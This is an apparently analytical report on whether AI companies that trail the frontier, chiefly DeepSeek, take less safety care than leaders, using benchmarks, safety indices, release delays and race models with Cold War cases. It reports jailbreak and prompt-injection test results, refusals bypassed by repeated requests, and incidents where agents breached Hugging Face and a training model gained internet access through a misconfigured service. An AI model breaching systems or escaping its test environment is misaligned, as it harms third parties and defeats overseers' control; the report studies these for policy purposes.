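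Some of the difference between the two estimates comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own report, and models may have seen questions from public benchmarks during training. But the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, promotes American AI abroad, so it benefits if DeepSeek looks weak. CAISI published its method, though, and checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's scores.

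*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only the hacking skills of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier and V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leader in hacking even when it was new.

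Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of the same kind of gap, which put the best open models about three months behind in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. For hacking, Epoch's October 2026 estimate is six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

| Who measured | What they measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, reasoning | 3–6 months |
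| Epoch AI | Best open models, general capability | 4 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro, long simulated attack | more than 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open model, hacking | 6–7 months |

DeepSeek's latest claims are more ambitious, including that its October model beat Claude Opus 5 by 77 to 74 on a programming test. The result is the company's own, reported by the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times in *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*, and nobody independent seems to have confirmed it. Early outside evidence on the September version suggested that its advantage was price more than intelligence, according to Franzen.

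These figures put DeepSeek several months behind, which is a serious commercial disadvantage but not a hopeless one. It has little reason to quit, and a successful gamble could plausibly bring it close to the leaders.

### What it has published about safety

The original R1 report described some training to make the model less harmful. It mentioned that this training lowered R1's score on a quiz of Chinese facts, because the model refused to answer some of the questions. The report gave no results from safety tests.

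Eight months later, in September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, to which DeepSeek had added safety material in response to reviewers' comments. The supplement covers public safety benchmarks, 1,120 of the company's own questions in Chinese and English, tests in 50 languages, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek concluded that R1 was moderately safe, about as safe as the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

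DeepSeek rated R1 much safer when combined with a filter that it runs on its own service. The filter flags conversations that match a list of risky keywords, and another model reviews those and decides whether to withdraw the answer. People who download R1 don't get the filter, and the paper advises anyone offering the model to the public to build a similar one.

V4's report returned to the earlier pattern. *DeepSeek-V4* evaluates the model on knowledge, reasoning, programming, long documents, Chinese writing, web search and office work, but its chapters on evaluation and limitations contain no tests of misuse, jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities. The limitations it discusses are a complicated design and unstable training runs.

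DeepSeek may do more safety testing than it publishes. The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025, citing one unnamed source, that the company had tested its models for risks such as copying themselves and carrying out cyberattacks. Outsiders cannot judge these tests while they remain private.

In December 2024 DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed an industry alliance's voluntary commitments, which include setting up safety teams and testing models before release. These are less specific than the commitments 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. DeepSeek didn't sign the Seoul commitments, and by the end of 2025 it had published no plan that set such a limit.

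### What Chinese rules require

Unlike most countries, China makes developers test chatbots before launch. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion.

A 2024 technical standard, which became a national standard in November 2025, sets out the requirements for the assessment. It lists 31 risks, and the company must keep at least 2,000 test questions that cover them. The company must put at least 1,000 of these to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of another set that it should answer.

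Eight of the 31 risks are political, such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Others include discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of privacy. The 2024 text also tells companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't require a company to find out what someone abroad could do with a downloaded copy of its model.

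A DeepSeek model can therefore comply with Chinese law and still help a hacker. The rules give the company a strong reason to make its models refuse political requests, but only a weak reason to work on other safeguards.

### What outsiders found

In January 2025 researchers at the network company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated jailbreak to test whether AI models would comply with 50 harmful requests, chosen at random from a benchmark. DeepSeek's R1 complied with all 50. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B complied with 96%, OpenAI's GPT-4o with 86% and its o1-preview with 26%. Cisco sells products that protect companies' AI systems, so it gains from alarming results. But the benchmark is public and the test cost less than $50, so others could easily repeat it.

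Researchers at Mondragon University and the University of Seville used 1,260 prompts without an attack of this kind and judged 12% of R1's answers unsafe, compared with 1.2% of those from OpenAI's o3-mini. OpenAI had given the team early access to o3-mini, and the team noted that OpenAI's service blocked some prompts before the model could answer. The test therefore partly compared R1 alone with o3-mini plus a filter.

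CAISI ran a broader evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of them complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using software, by hiding malicious instructions in material they had to read. Agents using DeepSeek's model were 12 times as likely as those using American models to follow the instructions. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, so there was clearly a political interest in the findings. But that doesn't explain away a gap of 94% to 8%, and the academic result points in the same direction.

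Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a rival of DeepSeek, made a similar complaint in February 2025. He said R1 had done worse than almost any other model Anthropic had tested at withholding information about biological weapons, though he didn't think the model was dangerous yet. Anthropic didn't publish the details of the test.

There is less evidence about V4. CAISI's 2026 evaluation measured only capability and cost. AISI found that V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, mostly those that involved taking software apart to see how it works, but that repeating the request a few times got past the refusals.

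### What open weights do to safeguards

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't watch the copies for misuse, ban their users, fix their weaknesses or withdraw them, as it could if it kept the model on its own computers. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still helps a little, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often undo it easily. DeepSeek's own measure of R1's safety depended heavily on a filter that people who downloaded the model never received.

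AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. Companies and governments with access to the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar skills and no monitoring. V4 Pro was also cheaper to run. One run of the simulated network attack cost about $1.19 at DeepSeek's prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, although V4 Pro didn't get as far.

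Epoch's findings on GLM-5.3 cast doubt on Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a follower does no harm at a level of capability the leader has already passed. In October 2026 Epoch reported that the model had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already published the fixes, but users hadn't yet received the updates, so they were still exposed to weaknesses that the developers knew how to fix.

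Other open models have the same problem. The Decoder reported that when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model helped with attacks without objecting, and its safeguards didn't stop it.

### Chips, size, openness or priorities

A shortage of chips can't explain missing tests, because most tests need very little computing power. AISI's 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, would use at most 875 million tokens. At $3.48 per million, the highest price CAISI lists for V4 Pro, that would cost a customer about $3,000 and DeepSeek itself presumably less.

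Some safety work uses a lot of chips, such as running filters that review conversations and doing research that trains many experimental models. The filters take computing power that could serve paying users, which is a problem for a company whose service keeps slowing down. A shortage could therefore explain weaker monitoring and less safety research, but it is a poor explanation for a technical report without safety results.

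A comparison with OpenAI supports this. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which by Epoch's estimate took 4.9 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, only slightly more than V3.2. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers retrained the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, to see how capable a malicious user could make it. OpenAI had also postponed the release for more safety tests. It had plenty of chips and a large safety staff for this work, but the case shows that neither open weights nor a training run of DeepSeek's size rules out serious testing.

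DeepSeek's small size may matter more than its shortage of chips. It had fewer than 200 employees in early 2025, and designing a good test for dangerous biology takes specialists whom a small company may not have. But DeepSeek did find people for other evaluations of V4. It collected about 200 programming tasks from more than 50 of its engineers and kept the best 30. It also ran a blind comparison of V4's office work with Claude Opus 4.6's, and surveyed 85 employees about whether they would use V4 as their main programming model. Alibaba, which has more than 100,000 employees, hadn't published a plan for managing extreme risks by the end of 2025 either.

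Open release explains much of the weakness in DeepSeek's safeguards. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek, and its openly released Llama 3.1 was almost as easy to jailbreak as R1. But Meta published tests of whether Llama 3.1 would help people plan cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons, so releasing weights doesn't prevent a company from testing the model first.

Z.ai has a similar shortage of chips, and the US government put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025. It had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, which suggests that DeepSeek could have done so too. Signing didn't produce stronger safeguards, though. AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the two companies' models.

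Of the possible explanations, DeepSeek's priorities fit the evidence best. The company does the testing that its regulator demands, and it published its most detailed safety results when a journal's reviewers asked for more, though it was no less short of chips in either case. It included no such results with V4, and nobody with power over that release seems to have required them.

Being behind could still have shaped those priorities. DeepSeek has never led, so nobody can compare how it behaves when behind with how it behaves when ahead. However, pressure to catch the American companies seems an unlikely reason to skip a month of tests, since a month's delay would only widen the gap from eight months to nine. DeepSeek's nearest competitors are other Chinese developers. Epoch's list shows that Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba all released new models in April 2026, the same month as V4, and shares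 in Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell sharply when DeepSeek cut its prices in September. A month's delay matters much more in that contest for second place.

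## Whether trailing AI companies take less care than leaders

DeepSeek's habits may come from its country, size or founder as much as from its position relative to competitors, so it helps to compare several companies. For most of 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind built the most capable models. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese developers were usually months behind, although the order shifted with each release.

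### How companies score

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a questionnaire, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including Robert Trager, a co-author of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, then graded each company in each area, using their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

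| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | No |
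| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

The three leaders had the three highest scores, which would happen about once in 84 times if scores were unrelated to whether a company was leading. The leaders' average score is 2.3, and the other six companies' is 0.75.

Some of this difference comes from what the index counts. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, including whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. Another indicator is how well a company protects its safeguards against fine-tuning, which is further training that can remove them. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral can hardly do that, because they publish their models' weights. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The Future of Life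 Institute also wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies, so it has little reason to grade generously. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores aren't a certification of how safely any model behaves.

Below the top three, the order doesn't follow resources. Z.ai is short of chips but scored higher than xAI, which owns one of the world's largest AI data centres. Positions also change quickly. Meta rose from sixth to fourth between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

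Other ratings are narrower. In July 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI scored companies only on their plans for managing risk. Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, so Meta scored slightly higher than Google despite trailing it. A Stanford-led university group scores companies on 100 indicators of transparency, such as whether they disclose their training data. In December 2025 it gave IBM 95 and xAI 14. IBM isn't trying to build the most capable model, and it sells mainly to large businesses, which ask a lot of questions before they buy.

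### Late and missing safety reports

The dates of safety reports depend less on anyone's judgement. Developers usually publish a system card, a document describing a model's safety tests, when they release a new model. The delays for some well-known releases in 2025 were:

| Release | Date | Delay before a safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | None |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 7 August | None |
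| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 22 days |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 23 days |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 42 days |
| DeepSeek's R1 | 20 January | About 8 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No report |

xAI and DeepSeek had the longest delays, which is the best evidence in these dates that trailing companies take less care. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was at or near the top of several rankings when Google released it without a report. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a report because it wasn't a frontier model. xAI neglected its paperwork when it was closest to the front, since Grok 4 matched or beat the leaders' best models on several tests at its launch.

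A safety report published on time can still describe rushed tests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, where it had previously given them months.

The leaders' advantage is clearer in outside testing. The index's reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a wide range of tests and worked with several outside groups. They found large gaps in xAI's testing, including no data on whether its models could speed up AI research and no procedure linking bad results to release decisions.

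### Accidents at the leading laboratories

The most serious known incidents of summer 2026 involved the leaders' systems. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic said its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed a case of its own.

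On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training exploited a misconfigured network service and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (IT之家). The company has since built a control that can halt a research system's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

These incidents show that a leader can be careless, but not that leaders are more careless than laggards. Leaders run the most capable agents, which are the most likely to find a way out of a test. They also look harder for breaches. Anthropic seems to have found its own only when it went looking, and a company that keeps poor records of what its agents do might never discover a similar one.

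OpenAI accepted delays afterwards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, named the Hugging Face incident and the hacking skills of the company's next model, Astra, as signs of growing risk. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, admits that the new requirements slow its releases. The extra monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, according to eWeek. OpenAI did all this without a comfortable lead, as Anthropic was close to it or level, but only after an accident.

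Trailing companies sometimes delay releases too. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had held back its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Outsiders can't easily check this, since a delay for safety looks the same as a delay because the model isn't good enough. Zuckerberg was also arguing that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and the example helped his case.

### Promises that depend on rivals

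Some companies' safety policies take their competitive position into account. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the company's 2023 commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors, in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

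Anthropic promises to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In February, "highly capable" meant roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match or exceed those measures, delaying development if necessary. It does not promise a delay if a careless rival is close behind.

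In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, and Anthropic now states much the same in its policy. A laggard can therefore make the leader less careful by narrowing the gap, even if it cuts no corners itself.

Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research centre GovAI, gives another reason for replacing the company's old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic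 is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

The argument about pace is reasonable if the company that slows down is more careful than the one that overtakes it. But every developer probably believes it is the more careful one, and if all the leading companies adopted the same clause while they were close together, none of them would have promised to stop. The current version of the policy is a little stronger because Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, though this leaves the decision to the company.

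Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", whether it is ahead or behind. It must first confirm that the release has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

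OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. This argument holds only if the rival's model is about as capable. If a laggard's model barely reaches the level that OpenAI calls High while OpenAI's own is far above it, weakening the safeguards on OpenAI's model would give criminals help they couldn't get elsewhere. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

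The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause, and its reviewers said this had undermined safety frameworks generally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says the voluntary system is eroding before governments have set up a lasting replacement.

### Danger, money, law and culture

The best argument that a company's position in the race is not the main cause of carelessness starts from the fact that leaders meet new risks first. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software flaws, in some cases for less than $50 a run, and the company first released it only to a few trusted organisations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Developers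 of such systems need more safeguards than a company whose model can do nothing new. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

This explains only part of the difference, because trailing companies reach the same capabilities later. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added protections against biological misuse and published a report on its tests. DeepSeek published no safety results with V4, which CAISI estimated was about as capable as GPT-5.

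Leaders also have more to lose. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide. In June 2026 the US government suspended a new Anthropic model within days of its release, citing national security. Companies with fewer users and weaker models attract fewer lawsuits and less government scrutiny, so they have less reason to prepare for them.

A company's size affects how much care it takes, separately from its rank. Small companies often trail, so a shortage of specialist staff, like the one that may affect DeepSeek, can be mistaken for an effect of trailing.

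Law seems to explain a good deal of the difference. The five companies that published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are all American. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and a European Union code. California's law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, about 25 times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's V3.2, so it is designed to apply to leaders first. China's compulsory chatbot tests may help explain why Z.ai and Alibaba got their best grades in current harms, where both scored higher than Meta. Mistral's result is harder to explain by law, since the company works under European rules and came last. But the European Union couldn't fine companies under those rules until August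 2026, after the index's evidence cutoff.

Company culture may explain differences in care that danger, money and law don't. Unlike DeepSeek, xAI has plenty of money and chips, and it faces the same American laws as OpenAI. Yet the day before it launched Grok 4, its chatbot was posting praise of Hitler. Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023, when its models trailed OpenAI's. It made its firmest promise while it was behind and dropped it when it was at or near the front, the opposite of what we would expect if trailing companies took less care. However, the promise restricted Anthropic much less in 2023, because its models were nowhere near the danger thresholds.

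### What the market pays for

If customers punished unsafe products, every company would have a reason to be careful, whatever its rank. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies when customers do this. Tsoy models one AI developer that supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. The chatbots cut the agencies' costs but occasionally cause accidents, such as giving a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer can pay for safety training that benefits every agency, and each agency can pay for training that benefits only its own chatbot.

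Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because a safer chatbot also takes customers from rivals. Suppose two agencies sell similar services and each earn 100, and one pays for training that cuts its cost per sale, including the cost of accidents, by a tenth. In an illustrative calculation using Tsoy's equations, its profit rises to 136 before the cost of the training, and its rival's falls to 87. The agency would therefore pay up to 36 for training that is worth only 23 to the two agencies together.

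However, the developer may spend too little on safety because it collects only part of the benefit through its fees. A minimum safety standard raises spending, but a strict one can reduce profits so much that the developer leaves the market.

The main version of the model has only one developer, so it can't be used to compare leaders with laggards, but its logic also applies to a company that gives away its AI's weights. Such a company collects no fee from people who run the AI themselves, so it gets almost none of the benefit of making the AI safer for them. Many trailing developers have released their weights openly, which could lead them to underspend on safety even if they felt no pressure to catch up.

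Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, which the market gives companies less reason to prevent. A customer notices bad legal advice, but not a small rise in the chance that strangers will use the AI in an attack. This fits the grades, which were lowest across the industry for existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity. No company got more than a D+ in that area.

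### Data that would settle it

Comparing different companies at one moment can't separate these explanations, because the leaders are also richer, mostly closed, and subject to stricter laws. It would be more informative to follow the same companies as their position changes:

| If the main cause is | Then a company's care should |
|---|---|
| Position | Fall when it drops behind and recover when it catches up |
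| Danger | Rise with its models' capability, whatever its rivals have |
| Money | Rise with revenue and staff, whatever its rank |
| Law | Jump when a rule takes effect, but only if the rule covers it |
| Culture | Stay the same when its rank changes, and shift when its leadership does |

Google has been through such a change. In January 2023, weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, The New York Times reported that Google planned to speed up its reviews of new AI products and reconsider how much risk it would accept. This is evidence that a company's position affects how much care it takes. But Google did not simply become more careful again after catching up. In March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report.

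Surprise releases by rivals would also help answer this question, because they change a company's position without changing its culture or the law. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would bring some releases forward. OpenAI launched its deep research tool six days later and published the safety report more than three weeks after that. This is only one case, and OpenAI may already have planned the launch date, but it suggests that a leader can hurry when a laggard gets closer.

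Researchers could collect release dates, report dates and the gap in months for every major model since 2023. They would also need figures that companies rarely publish, including how many days each model was tested, what share of computing power went to safety, and which releases safety staff delayed or stopped. For accidents, they would need to know how many hours agents ran and how much of that time the company monitored, since otherwise the companies that look hardest for accidents will appear the most dangerous.

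## Telling rivals how far behind they are

OpenAI learned from the release of R1 how close a trailing company had come. Companies and governments can decide how much their rivals learn about their progress. Some models suggest they should reveal as little as possible, while others suggest secrecy is more dangerous than disclosure.

### Three versions of one race

Armstrong and colleagues model a race won by the team with the highest capability minus safety, under three assumptions about what the teams know. With two teams, an enmity of 1, and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is 0% if neither team knows any capability, even its own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if each knows both.

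Two ignorant teams that both take full precautions each win half the time. If one lowers its safety by 0.02, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A safe win is worth 1 and a loss is worth nothing, so this adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. But the team also now has a 2% risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, which takes away 0.01. The cut gains nothing, and larger cuts lose more than they gain, so both teams stay completely safe.

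A team that knows only its own capability expects to win 90% of the time if that capability is 1.8, so it has a lot to lose from a disaster. If its capability is 0.2, it expects to win 10% of the time and has very little to lose from extra risk. In equilibrium, each team's safety is half its capability, which is 0.9 for the strong team and 0.1 for the weak one.

The weak team gains nothing overall by lowering its safety slightly. If it lowers its safety by 0.02, it overtakes rivals up to 0.04 more capable than itself, because those rivals use half of their extra capability for safety. That adds two percentage points to its chance of winning. A win at a safety level of 0.1 is worth 0.1, so the gain is 0.002. But the team also takes an extra 2% risk in the 10% of races it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.002.

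If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals the gap between them, up to a maximum of 1, because enmity is 1. Averaging over all possible gaps gives the 42%.

Public knowledge of capabilities leads to high risk more often than private knowledge does. With private knowledge, weak teams are reckless, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. The winner's disaster risk therefore exceeds 75% only when both capabilities are below 0.5, which happens 6% of the time. With public knowledge, close rivals are reckless, and the winner's risk exceeds 75% whenever the teams are within 0.25 of each other, however capable they are. This happens 23% of the time.

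The order isn't fixed, though. These are the chances of disaster with two teams and other values:

| Capabilities range from 0 to | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In the first row, the race is safer when every team's capability is public than when each team keeps its own private. When teams differ more in capability, keeping it private is safer, because two weak teams rarely race each other.

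The number of teams also affects the risk. If capabilities range from 0 to 10 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5% when knowledge is private, since a weak team is less likely to beat four others. When knowledge is public, the same change raises the risk from 10% to 22%.

Total ignorance is never worse than private or public knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to total ignorance, because groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead to it. Companies now constantly test their models against each other's, so they can't return to that state and the choice is between private and public knowledge.

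### How luck changes the answer

In that model, the higher score always wins. When Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, public knowledge often becomes the safer option.

At a decisiveness of 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time, and one that is 0.5 ahead wins about 95%. Without luck, two states that know they are exactly level end up taking no precautions. With luck, a small cut in precautions only slightly improves a state's chance of winning. By the paper's equations, each state's safety is then 2 divided by the product of decisiveness and enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, safety is 0.22 at a decisiveness of 10, 0.37 at 6 and 0.74 at 3, and level rivals take full precautions when decisiveness is below about 2.2.

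More luck in the race reduces the danger more slowly when states don't know each other's strength. The danger then comes mostly from weak states, and the gap between winner and loser tends to be large, so a little luck hardly changes each state's odds. When states do know each other's strength, those that are far apart can also see the gap and compete less hard.

In the paper's main example, where enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above 6, and safer when it is below 6. That threshold applies only to this example. Even there, openness doesn't seem to add much risk, because if luck disappears completely, the original model's formulas give a risk of about 49% with either public or private knowledge.

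Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest it is low early in a technology's development and rises as the path becomes clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the United States could forecast roughly when it would have a bomb, and it spent far more on building one. A race to train bigger models by a known method looks fairly decisive, whereas the newcomers' bets on other kinds of AI depend more on luck.

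The paper's advice is therefore to be open early and secretive late. But going quiet also gives rivals information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb. An AI company that published its results for years and then stopped could alarm its rivals in the same way.

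### Four cases from the Cold War

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with four historical cases:

| Case | Gap to a capable leader | Did rivals know the gap? | Their verdict on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| American missile build-up | Large, or so the Americans thought | No | High |
| Space race after Sputnik | Small | Yes | High |
| South Africa's atomic bomb | Small | No | Low |
| States that accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Large | Yes | Low |

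The cases fit the theory neatly in the table, but the history of each one is less tidy.

**The missile gap.** The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force, hoping the Americans would accept that they were far behind. The US Air Force believed the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. By 1961 the Americans had 40 and the Soviets had four, according to the paper, and the American total later reached about a thousand. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this buildup if it had credibly shared its real numbers.

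That explains the start of the build-up better than the rest of it. The Air Force's estimates were the highest in Washington, and President Eisenhower, who had seen photographs from spy planes, doubted them. In February 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, and by September satellite pictures had confirmed this. The first Minuteman missiles, which made up most of the later force, entered service in October 1962. The government settled on 1,000 of them when it already knew it was ahead. The case is also about how many missiles to build, while the model is about skipping precautions.

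The events that followed are a better test of the theory, and they count against it. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that American nuclear forces were far superior to the Soviet Union's. The claim was true, and Khrushchev knew it. According to the theory, a gap this large and public should have led the Soviet Union to relax. Instead, Khrushchev decided the following spring to send missiles to Cuba. The speech was at most one of his reasons, but the Soviet Union did not calm down after learning that the United States knew of its weakness.

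The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957, was an unusually believable signal because anyone with a suitable radio could hear it. The paper treats it as proof that two close rivals will race recklessly once they know they are close. Sputnik did make the US hurry. That December, the US Navy tried to launch a small satellite on a rocket that was still being tested, and the rocket blew up on live television, though nobody was hurt.

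The eventual American success owed little to cutting corners. Wernher von Braun's Army team already had a rocket that could probably have put a satellite into orbit in 1956, but the government had given the job to the Navy. After Sputnik, it let the Army try, and the Army succeeded within three months. Eisenhower was less alarmed than the press and Congress. Sputnik also convinced many Americans that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles generally, which made Khrushchev's later false boasts easier to believe.

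The paper credits secrecy with preventing a race, because South Africa's rivals didn't know how advanced its bomb programme was. Several details are wrong or doubtful. The paper calls the first weapon thermonuclear, but South Africa's six bombs were simple uranium devices. South Africa was also never close to being a capable leader, because its most powerful adversary was the Soviet Union. The programme wasn't fully secret either. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a test in the Kalahari desert, and pressure from Moscow, Washington and others made South Africa abandon the test. The main reason South Africa's neighbours didn't join a nuclear race is that they lacked the means.

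The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being while the others promise not to build any. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that most countries knew they were hopelessly behind and chose safe nuclear power instead. They say Argentina and Brazil could have built a bomb but didn't want to risk a race. Many states gave up the idea, but American protection and pressure also influenced several of them. Knowing it was behind didn't stop North Korea, which joined the treaty, built weapons anyway and left in 2003. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to enmity.

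Argentina and Brazil don't fit the explanation. Both refused to sign the treaty until the 1990s and developed ways to enrich uranium partly in secret. They were each other's main rivals and fairly evenly matched, so by the paper's logic openness should have made things worse. But Argentina told Brazil about its enrichment plant the day before announcing it in 1983, and Brazil did the same in 1987. Their presidents visited each other's plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint inspection agency. Both had returned to civilian government by then, which probably mattered more than the information did. Still, they are the clearest example here of close rivals becoming calmer as they learned more about each other.

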